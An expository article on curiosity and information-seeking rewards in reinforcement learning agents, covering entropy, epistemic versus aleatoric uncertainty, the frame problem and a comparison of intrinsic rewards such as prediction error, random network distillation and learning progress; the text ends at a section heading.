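# Curiosity, information seeking and precision weighting: do they keep widening an agent's world model?

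## World models, uncertainty and what widening means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that acts on its surroundings and gets information back from them. Most designers score an agent on how well it does some task. Since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an early computational form of curiosity, others have also scored agents on what they learn, so that an agent seeks out things it cannot yet predict. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, leads to similar behaviour by different reasoning. It holds that perception and action both serve to minimise free energy, a bound on how surprising the agent's observations are, and that an agent rates a plan more highly for being informative.

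An agent of either sort acts to reduce its own uncertainty. Whether it will keep enlarging the range of things it models for as long as it runs depends on several further facts about the agent. The question is also harder to answer because "uncertainty" and "widening" each have more than one meaning.

### Agents, policies and world models

At each step, the agent's surroundings are in some state. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and picks an action, which helps determine the next state. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on the history of observations and actions. A reward is a number that measures progress towards a goal, and reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Some rewards come from a task, such as points in a game. Others, including curiosity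 rewards, are intrinsic, which means the agent computes them from its own experience.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and models of how a system changes over time, and adopts a broad definition that covers all of them. A narrower definition is enough for discussing curiosity. Here, a world model means what an agent has learned about how its surroundings behave, which it uses to predict observations and the results of actions. Active inference researchers call this a generative model. Zhu notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the world. A model of the atmosphere for weather forecasting works better because it leaves out nearly everything on the ground. Since every world model omits something, the important question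 is whether the agent will ever add what is missing.

Agents that have a working policy but no separate world model probably still have one in a hidden form. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals, its policy encodes an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from how the agent acts when given different goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and reaches a similar result for less general agents. Both results require varied goals, so they don't guarantee a world model in an agent that is good at only one narrow task.

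### Entropy, and the part of it that data can remove

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which proves that, apart from the choice of unit, it is the only one to meet three modest requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. It should rise with the number of equally likely outcomes. And if someone splits a choice into two stages, the uncertainty of the whole should equal that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. An event with probability 0.9 has 0.47 bits, and a certain one has none.

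A lamp's maker built it to come on either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and chose between the two at random. An observer who doesn't know which was chosen should average the two cases and predict that the lamp will come on with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same prediction as for a fair coin, so it has the same entropy, 1 bit.

Observation reduces the lamp's one bit of uncertainty but not the coin's. After a thousand tosses, the next toss of the coin is as uncertain as the first. After a few dozen looks at the lamp, the observer will almost certainly know which way its maker built it, and the entropy of the next look will have dropped to about 0.47 bits, where it stays. The 0.53 bits lost were reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. The remaining 0.47 bits are irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, as is all of the coin's uncertainty.

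An agent cannot tell from a single probability whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin that someone knows to be fair with a coin about which they know nothing. They would predict heads with a probability of one half for both. In the paper's other example, a person who knows no Swahili is as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail as they would be about a coin toss, but they can find the answer in a dictionary. To distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, an agent has to track how unsure it is about the hypotheses themselves, such as which way the maker built the lamp, as well as how unsure it is about the next observation.

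The 0.53 bits are also the information gain of the first look, which is how much an agent should expect that look to reduce its uncertainty about the lamp's construction. That uncertainty starts at one bit because there are two equally likely cases. One look cannot remove all of it because the lamp sometimes indicates the wrong case.

### Three rooms

A small example uses both the coin and the lamp. At every step, an agent chooses one of three rooms to enter and sees either "light" or "dark" there. In the coin room, a fair coin toss at each step decides which it sees. In the machine room, the light comes on with a fixed probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent starts out considering the two values equally likely. The sealed room is always dark. The agent knows all of this except which probability is the true one in the machine room.

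| Room | Chance of light | Entropy of the first observation | Reducible part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Machine | 0.9 or 0.1, at even odds | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one room has anything to teach, and an agent that looked at total entropy alone could not tell it from the coin room.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, in effect analyses the first two of these rooms. Every data point comes from a place where outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden fact governs the outcomes in another place. No amount of data from the coin-flipping place changes the uncertainty about the other place, which would stay at 0.53 bits with the numbers above. In the version where the hidden fact fixes the outcome completely, a full bit of uncertainty remains even after unlimited data from the coin-flipping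 place, but one look in the other place removes it.

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young objects that this definition rests on an unstated assumption that the additional data will be *of the same sort*. Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on where the next data can come from, which matters in practice for an agent that chooses its own data. The agent could reduce the machine room's 0.53 bits by going in, but if it never does, they are effectively noise. Rare visits reduce them slowly, because when only a small fraction of the data comes from the informative place, the total amount needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

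Noise depends on the agent as well as on the world. Suppose the speed of a mechanically thrown coin determined the light in the coin room. An agent that recorded the speed of each throw might learn to predict the light, while an agent with no variable for speed would see pure chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the effect with two groups of data points that overlap when plotted along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the same effect in physical models, where tracking more hidden quantities can reveal structure in what looked like noise. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), researchers disagree about what to call such uncertainty. One school calls it irreducible because nothing in the current model class (all the hypotheses the agent can consider)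 would remove it, and another calls it reducible because a better model class would.

An agent will treat a pattern outside its model class as noise. If it is rewarded for removing reducible uncertainty, it will therefore get no reward for investigating that pattern. It can be perfectly curious by its own measure and still miss the most interesting pattern in its environment.

### The frame problem

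An agent can also fail when its model contains the right facts. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon, which the robot knew but never connected with its plan. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its planned actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, but its bomb explodes while it is still adding to its list of implications to ignore.

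This is the frame problem, the question of how an agent picks out what is relevant to a situation without checking everything it knows. The name first referred to a narrower problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking in 1969 for a way to describe actions in formal logic without also listing everything each action leaves unchanged. Listing all of these unchanged properties for M actions and N properties takes nearly M × N extra statements, or close to 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have more or less solved this version, but the wider problem is still open, at least for agents that reason over explicit stored facts. One common shortcut is to update only the facts that an action directly concerns. A robot that does this when it takes a cup out of a cupboard will believe that the spoon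 in the cup is still in the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that no rule set in advance can determine which facts to check, because anything could turn out to be relevant.

This problem remains even when an agent has no reducible uncertainty left, so more learning would not solve it. Dennett illustrates this by supposing that the second robot knows the exact probability of everything its actions might do. It knows there is a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves, but it also knows the chance that the wheels will squeak and the chance that the room contains no elephants. It still has to find the one probability that matters before the bomb goes off.

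Entropy doesn't account for importance, so a bit about the colour of the walls counts for as much as a bit about the bomb. An agent that seeks information therefore needs something else to steer it towards what is worth modelling, such as a task, a designer's choice of variables or its own prior beliefs. Some defenders of predictive theories of the mind answer that relevance is simply precision, the reliability an agent assigns to a signal, but Reynolds (2024) disputes this in *Framing the predictive mind*. A larger model also takes longer to search for relevant facts, so widening it can leave the agent slower or clumsier at using the information it has.

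Real systems, as well as imaginary robots, can have this difficulty. *ProRAC* (2025) tested how well language models keep track of the effects of actions. It found that models of that time, despite all the facts stored in them, sometimes failed to update the state of objects that an action had affected.

### Coverage, estimates and scope

"Learning more about the world" can mean three things. An agent's coverage grows when it gathers data on a wider range of situations. Its estimates improve when it predicts more accurately what it already represents. Its scope grows when its world model comes to represent new variables or kinds of thing. Only growth in coverage or scope counts as widening.

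*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) gives a clear example of coverage. One of its simulated agents moved around a grid of floor, walls, lava and slippery ice, and represented its state as two coordinates and the direction it was facing. For each state, it counted where each action had led. With a reward for information gain, the agent explored the grid more thoroughly than with any other reward tested, but it still represented the world by position and direction alone. It kept separate counts for each slippery square and had no general concept of ice, so what it learned on one icy square didn't help it on another.

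An agent that is improving its estimates may not appear to be exploring. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several curiosity rewards on a grid in which one half was learnable and the other half random. Among the methods that weren't given the true noise level, the one with the lowest final prediction error spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An agent moving at random spent 42.6% of its steps there. Revisiting learnable squares was useful because it could improve the model even if the agent reached no new ones. This was one small grid, but one would expect the same pattern wherever part of the world is noise.

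In the example of the two overlapping groups, a learner that adds a second feature to its description of each data point widens its scope, because it can represent a distinction that it could not represent before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features tends to lower the noise and raise the reducible uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data. So an agent's predictions can get worse at first, while its scope is growing.

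In the three rooms, each change can happen without the others. An agent that enters the sealed room for the first time extends its coverage, but its estimates and variables stay the same because it already knew the room was dark. An agent that has been in every room and then stays in the machine room goes from even odds to near certainty about the light, without seeing anywhere new or adding anything to its model. An agent that adds a variable for the hour of the day before it has looked at a clock increases its scope, but its data and predictions don't change.

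Prediction error is the easiest measure for researchers to report. When it falls, the agent's estimates have improved, but that alone is not evidence of widening. Coverage can also mislead, because researchers can only measure it against a list of situations. In the rooms, the list has three entries, and the agent can finish it in three steps. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, distinguish environments that are only complex from open-ended ones, where genuinely new things turn up. Given enough time, an agent could exhaust a closed system, however complicated. In an open-ended environment, it may have data on every situation its variables can describe and still be unable to represent the next thing it meets. According to Lange and Kording, people cope partly by building new causal models on the spot.

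### What a judge has to ask

Judging whether an information-seeking agent will keep widening its model requires answering five questions. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What is the agent rewarded for? A reward for surprise and a reward for information gain would send it to different rooms.
2. How long does that reward last? The machine room holds one bit about its own setting, and no policy will get more than that out of it.
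3. What competes with the reward? An agent that also prefers darkness has a reason to sit in the sealed room.
4. How does the agent weigh evidence? If it treats what it sees in the machine room as nearly worthless, it will stay close to even odds however often the light comes on.
5. Can the model grow? An agent whose variables are "which room" and "light or dark" can learn everything those variables allow and never represent whatever drives the machine.

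## Choosing a curiosity reward: prediction error, novelty and learning progress

The simplest curiosity reward is based on prediction error. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the worse its prediction, the larger its reward. Schmidhuber's original version worked this way, but as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) recount in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, it soon had problems in random surroundings, where an agent can keep making errors forever. Later rewards are based on novelty or on improvement in the agent's predictions, and they fail in other ways.

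### Surprise in the three rooms

The surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An outcome with even odds carries 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 carries 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 carries 3.32 bits. Expected surprise, the average over all outcomes, is the entropy of the agent's prediction.

Expected surprise stays at 1 bit in the coin room and 0 in the sealed room, but falls in the machine room. After one look, the agent considers one of the machine's settings nine times as likely as the other, so it expects to see the same thing again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its expected surprise is then 0.68 bits, and further visits lower it towards the room's 0.469 bits of noise.

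| Expected surprise in bits | 1st visit | 2nd visit | 3rd visit | 4th visit | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine (average) | 1 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent always enters the room with the highest expected surprise. At the start, the coin room and the machine room tie. If the agent tries the machine first, the expected surprise is then 0.32 bits higher in the coin room, so the agent moves there and never comes back, even though it still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the machine's setting. If it tries the coin first, the tie remains and it may never enter the machine room.

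Now suppose the reward is learning progress, the drop in expected surprise from one visit to the next. The coin room gives no reward. The machine room gives 0.32 bits, then 0.09, then 0.06, and so on, for a total of about 0.53 bits. The agent therefore leaves the coin and studies the machine until it knows the setting. After that, no room gives any reward, and the agent picks rooms at random.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

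An agent that sees the world through a camera or a game screen cannot list every possible outcome with its probability, so it usually predicts the next image and uses the squared error as its measure of surprise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why raw pixels are a poor prediction target. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never learn to predict where each leaf will be, so it could earn reward by watching them indefinitely, even though the leaves have no effect on it.

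Their remedy is to compress each image $s$ into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and to predict those. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the features, which have no reason to record anything unrelated to the agent's actions. A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The reward is the size of its error, with $\eta$ setting the scale:

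$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The team tested this in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game, on a map of nine rooms where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. From the most distant starting point, the feature-predicting agent learned to reach the vest in 66% of runs. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever learned to reach it. In an easier version, the team replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The feature-predicting agent still scored perfectly, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than it had without the noise.

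This design can limit what the world model covers. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features learned from an inverse model may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The forward model predicts only these features, so the agent gets no reward for failing to predict anything they omit.

The reward can also run out too early. Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, because clearing it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in every time, so it received no sign that there was anything beyond the pit.

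Similarly, when this agent was moved to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 units with no further training, but only 97 after further training there on curiosity alone. It had reached a point it could not pass and already knew everything before that point, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly degraded. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. There was still plenty to learn in the world, but the agent could not reach it by following its reward.

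### Fifty-four environments and a noisy television

Burda and colleagues ran the largest early test of prediction error as an agent's only reward. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two physics simulations, a version of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles, and two mazes. They withheld the score and the signal that a game had ended. Agents using inverse-model features still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained, randomly initialized network did so in 70%.

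In Mario, the agent discovered 11 levels when trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game. In two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

The team's explanation is that game designers lead players through a series of new sights, so seeking novelty tends to raise the score. An agent could do worse than random play if score had little to do with novelty or if it explored inefficiently. The percentages therefore measure how well curiosity suits games that people designed, and are only indirect evidence of how much the agents learned about those games.

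The same study tested the noisy-television problem, which until then was mostly a thought experiment. If outcomes are random, even a perfect model makes errors, and the average curiosity reward equals the entropy of the outcome, as in the coin room. The researchers used a nine-room maze with a single reward for reaching a goal. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, but one that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents had a goal reward to draw them away from the screen, which an agent with only curiosity would lack.

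Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural trap, with no television added, in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a car robs banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze, and nobody can predict exactly when the car's dynamite will explode. An agent with the reward from Pathak and colleagues kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite.

### Counting visits

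Another approach is to reward the agent for going where it has rarely been. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, common choices for the reward are

$$r = \frac{1}{n(s)} \quad\text{or}\quad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Under the second, the reward for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the reward for the first. In the three rooms, a count-based agent doesn't get stuck on the coin, because the coin's reward shrinks like any other. But because a visit lowers the reward whether or not the agent learns anything from it, the agent also spends about a third of its time in the sealed room, where it has nothing to learn.

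Exact counts are of little use when the agent sees images, since it will see almost every image only once. Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts in 2016 to deal with this. The agent trains a model that gives each image a probability, $\rho$, based on what it has seen so far. It then updates the model on the image and reads off the new probability, $\rho'$. If these were simple frequencies, $\rho$ would be $n/N$ and $\rho'$ would be $(n+1)/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the total number of images seen. Solving for $n$ gives the pseudo-count:

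$$\hat n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For example, if an image's probability rises from 2 in 100 to 3 in 101, its pseudo-count is 2. An image that the agent has never seen can still have a positive count if the model treats it as similar to images it has seen. Two situations that differ in an important but visually small way may therefore share a count.

### Random network distillation

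Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the agent a prediction problem whose answer never varies. One neural network, the target, keeps its initial random settings and turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The reward is its error:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

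The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor's error is useful because it tends to be small for observations like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor never has to predict a random outcome. Because both networks have the same design, the predictor is also able to represent the target's outputs. In the coin room, the only observations are light and dark. The predictor soon learns the output for each, and the reward fades however random their order.

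A predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly everywhere would give no reward, even for places the agent had never seen. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Predictors that had seen more examples of that digit made smaller errors on new images of it, so the error did track familiarity.

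The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and the first level has 24 rooms. Agents trained on this reward alone, without the game score, consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Agents trained on both the reward and the score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity.

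An otherwise identical agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400. The researchers had set the game to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so near a doorway the agent could not tell whether its next step would take it through. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, earning reward from the uncertainty this caused.

Random network distillation also had limits. To finish the first level, the player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small, and the agent rarely stumbled on this strategy. Burda and colleagues conclude that the method explores the consequences of short-term decisions well but cannot coordinate decisions over long periods. Once the agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it often kept jumping back and forth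 over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that such dangerous moments kept seeming new because they remained rare in its experience.

### Noise with an endless supply of images

Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed that noise can stop random network distillation from exploring well, although OpenAI had described the method as "immune to the noisy-TV problem" when announcing it. In MiniGrid, a family of simple grid mazes, they gave agents a useless action that filled about half of the next observation with random values. Random network distillation explored well without this action but poorly with it. The action did not affect ensembles, which are groups of models whose disagreement is used to estimate information gain.

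The ensembles were not robust in every test. In Mario and Space Invaders, the team added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and both methods were vulnerable to it. This is probably because there were so many different images. The predictor soon learns both faces of a coin, but a television with a vast supply of pictures can show something unfamiliar each time. Random network distillation counts each picture as a new observation, even though the agent learns nothing about the game from it.

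Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed training the agent's model to predict the variance of the next observation, $\hat\Sigma$, as well as its average value, $\hat\mu$, and subtracting the expected noise from the reward:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma_{t+1})$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of the separate parts of the observation. This agent explored well in the noisy versions of all three games, but its performance depended on a setting that controls how readily the model predicts noise. At the value the team chose for MiniGrid, the agent reached 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. At ten times that value, it reached 85 without the television and 5 with it. Variance estimates are also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent most needs them.

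### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber had already proposed a more direct answer in 1991, rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error. This reward, called learning progress, removes the trap in principle, because an agent's predictions don't improve when it watches noise. But as late as 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

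Suppose the agent in the machine room already knows that the light comes on nine times in ten. Its surprise is still 0.15 bits when the light comes on and 3.32 bits when it doesn't. If it compared one visit with the next, it would record a large setback whenever the room was dark and a large improvement when the light next came on, while learning nothing. It has to compare average surprise over similar situations, so it needs a way to decide which situations are similar.

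In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a learning-progress reward on a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot. They put it on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to bite or bash. Its program divided its experiences into regions, tracked the average prediction error in each, and favoured actions in regions where the error was falling fastest. The robot started with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where there was nothing to learn. We would want a curious agent to explore in this order, but the researchers had chosen the robot's sensors and possible movements in advance.

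Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, adapt the idea for neural networks. One network predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its squared error, $\varepsilon_t$. A second network, $g$, learns what error the previous version of the first would be expected to make after a given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The reward is the difference:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

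Both networks update at regular intervals, and the reward stays at zero until the agent has stored enough past errors to train the second network. Because of the logarithm, halving an error gives the same reward whether the error was large or small.

Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least proportional to information gain, and that the two reach zero together. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem is weaker, because it allows a large reward to accompany a small gain. The proof also assumes simple, constant noise. In experiments with added noise, the method explored more of a three-dimensional maze than competing methods and scored higher in Atari games.

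Unlike prediction error, learning progress gives no reward for a pattern until the agent starts to learn it. Suppose the light in a fourth room follows a long repeating sequence that the agent can recognise only after hundreds of visits. The agent's predictions wouldn't improve at first, so the room would give no reward, just like the coin room, and a learning-progress agent would probably leave before it recognised the pattern. It may therefore neglect the problems that would widen its model most, if those take a long time to learn.

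In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of goals. His agent pursues goals where it expects to do better than its current estimate, and stops pursuing a goal once that estimate is accurate. He argues that this would lead to open-ended learning. But the goals in his formal model are states of a given environment, so the agent could master all of them without adding a new variable to its model.

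### Losing track of a frontier

Even a reward that ignores noise can leave parts of the world unexplored. For example, an agent might start where two long corridors meet and earn $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a square. It explores fifty squares to the left, then happens to wander right and finds new squares there. By the time it has finished exploring the right-hand corridor, it has crossed the nearby squares on the left so often that they give almost no reward. The fifty-first square on the left would still give the full reward, but the squares leading to it give too little to draw the agent back.

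*Go-Explore* and its successor, *First return, then explore* (2020), call this detachment. The successor defines it as losing track of interesting areas to explore from, and hypothesizes that it affected many earlier algorithms. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, attributes it to a distant reward combined with forgetting. A neural network that trains on the right-hand corridor for long enough overwrites what it learned about the value of going left.

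Letting the reward grow back does not cure detachment, because the agent may lose and regain the same frontiers endlessly, as *First return, then explore* argues. Regrowth does suit a changing world, where old knowledge can go out of date, whereas using a reward that only shrinks means assuming that the world stays the same. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an early reward that grows back, from Richard Sutton in 1990, which increased with the time since the agent's last visit to a state.

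*Go-Explore* (2019) instead uses memory, keeping an archive of the interestingly different states the agent has reached and how it got to each. The agent picks one of these states, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. It waits to explore because random actions along a long route can prevent it from ever arriving, a problem the researchers call derailment.

Never Give Up, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, uses memory to sustain the reward. Its agent stores the features of the states it has met in the current episode, meaning a single play of the game, and gets a larger bonus for states that differ from them. The memory empties when a new episode starts. The agent multiplies this bonus by a measure of lifetime novelty from random network distillation, which can fall to 1 but no lower. The combined reward therefore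 never disappears during training. It can bring the agent back to old frontiers, but it also rewards revisiting familiar places. In the three rooms, the agent would visit all of them in every episode long after it had nothing left to learn there.

### What changed in 2026

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for being in situations from which its future is hard to predict. Their method, C-TeC, trains two networks to match each state $s$ and action $a$ with states $s_f$ that the agent reached later in the same run. The reward is the distance between the two networks' outputs. If the networks were perfect, its expected value would be

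$$\underbrace{H[S_f \mid s,a]}_{\text{surprise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\log p(s_f)]}_{\text{familiarity}}$$

The first term is large when many different futures might follow, and the second is large when those futures are places the agent has often visited. The agent therefore favours points from which it could reach many known but distant places. It adds any new places it finds along the way to the known ones.

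In simulated robot tasks, C-TeC covered more states than random network distillation or the method of Pathak and colleagues, and a humanoid trained with it learned to escape a maze by jumping over the wall. Compared with a recent method that uses episodic memory, C-TeC did better with the humanoid and in a survival game, about as well in another maze, and worse with a robot arm. A noisy television didn't affect its performance, because fresh noise at every step doesn't help the networks match a state to its future states.

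Mohamed and colleagues count it as an advantage that their reward does not fall to zero once the agent has covered its environment. This keeps the agent moving, but the reward can also stay high when nothing remains to learn. Judging from the formula, a door that led to a random familiar place each time should keep producing reward indefinitely.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) take nearly the opposite approach in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. They start from expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to a plan, and keep only the part that concerns learning how the world behaves. They then add a penalty for noise. In practice their agent, PRIME, doesn't predict the next state at all. It estimates what it could learn from the number of times, $N$, that it has tried an action in a given situation:

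$$r = \kappa\gamma^2 \tanh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right) - \lambda \log\!\left(1 + \frac{[V - \alpha E]_+}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

$V$ is the estimated noise in what follows the action, and $E$ is the novelty the agent expects within the next few steps. The brackets set negative values to zero, so the agent ignores noise on the way to something sufficiently new. The other symbols are fixed settings. The agent also holds the reward's components fixed for a period at a time, which gives its policy a stable target.

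As $N$ grows, the first term vanishes, leaving only the penalty. In the three rooms, such an agent would start by trying everything and end up in the sealed room, where there is no noise.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on two small grids. In the first, it caught 3.47 randomly moving butterflies per episode, against 3.26 for random network distillation and 1.72 for ensemble disagreement. In the second, a maze, it reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its best, while the other two methods reached it in 100%. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate had dropped to 4%, and every other agent driven by an intrinsic reward had also stopped reaching the exit reliably. The researchers regard this as the predicted behaviour of an agent that has no preferences and has learned its surroundings, and it is also a clear case of curiosity stopping when there is nothing left to learn in a small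 world.

Most of the older rewards remain in use. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards, including random network distillation, Never Give Up, C-TeC and a form of learning progress. The best match to real flies' turning behaviour and brain activity came from a different type of reward, one for developing a set of distinguishable skills. The study measured resemblance to flies, so it doesn't show which reward helps an agent learn most.

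The table sets out how each reward behaves and what an observer would see when it fails.

| Reward | What it seeks | When it fades | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Outcomes that the model gets wrong | When predictions become accurate, which never happens with noise | The agent stays at a source of randomness, or stalls in front of an obstacle |
| Visit counts | Rarely visited states | A little with every visit, whether or not the agent learned anything | The agent gives equal time to places with nothing to teach |
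| Random network distillation | Observations unlike earlier ones | Once the predictor has trained on similar observations | An endless supply of new images holds the agent, and it misses long-term plans |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | Errors larger than the expected noise | When errors match the predicted variance | Exploration collapses near noise if the settings are wrong |
| Learning progress | Situations where predictions are improving | When improvement stops, even temporarily | The agent abandons problems that are slow to yield |
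| Episodic novelty (Never Give Up) | States it has not yet met in this episode | During each episode, then it resets | The agent keeps touring places it already knows |
| Temporal contrastive (C-TeC) | Points that lead to many known, distant places | It does not reach zero | Reward stays high with nothing left to learn |
| Count bonus minus noise penalty (PRIME) | Rarely tried actions with predictable results | As counts rise | The agent stops exploring and settles where there is least noise |

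## Working out how long information gain keeps rewarding exploration

Information gain can be used to value an observation before the agent makes it, whereas learning progress rewards the agent after its predictions have improved. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley drew on Shannon's work to introduce a measure of this kind for designing experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Because the measure is in bits, we can also use it to calculate how much reward the agent's surroundings can ever supply.

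### What one look is worth

Let $W$ be whatever the agent doesn't know about the world, and $o$ its next observation. The expected information gain has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(W) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(W \mid o)\big] = H(o) - \mathbb{E}_W\big[H(o \mid W)\big]$$

Expected information gain is the agent's current uncertainty about the world minus the uncertainty it expects to have after looking. It also equals the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the truth about the world.

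In the machine room, $W$ is the machine's setting. Both forms give 0.531 bits for the first look, which leaves the agent with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the setting. In the coin room and the sealed room, both forms give zero.

| Expected gain in the machine room, in bits | 1st look | 2nd look | 3rd look | 4th look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From this look | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Total so far | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.862 | 0.922 |

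These figures are averages over what the agent might see, and a single look can leave it less certain than before. If it sees the light on its first look and darkness on its second, it returns to even odds and its uncertainty rises by 0.531 bits. Some designers therefore reward the size of the change in the agent's beliefs, measured by the relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old. The second look earns 0.737 bits on that measure. The two measures differ for individual looks but have the same average.

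Information gain also works in the room whose light follows a long repeating sequence, which a learning-progress agent would probably leave too early. If an agent's model class includes sequences of that length and the agent knows that the room repeats one, each look in the first cycle gives it up to one bit of information, because it reveals one more item of the sequence. The agent therefore has a reason to stay before its predictions improve.

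### Why the total cannot exceed the prior's entropy

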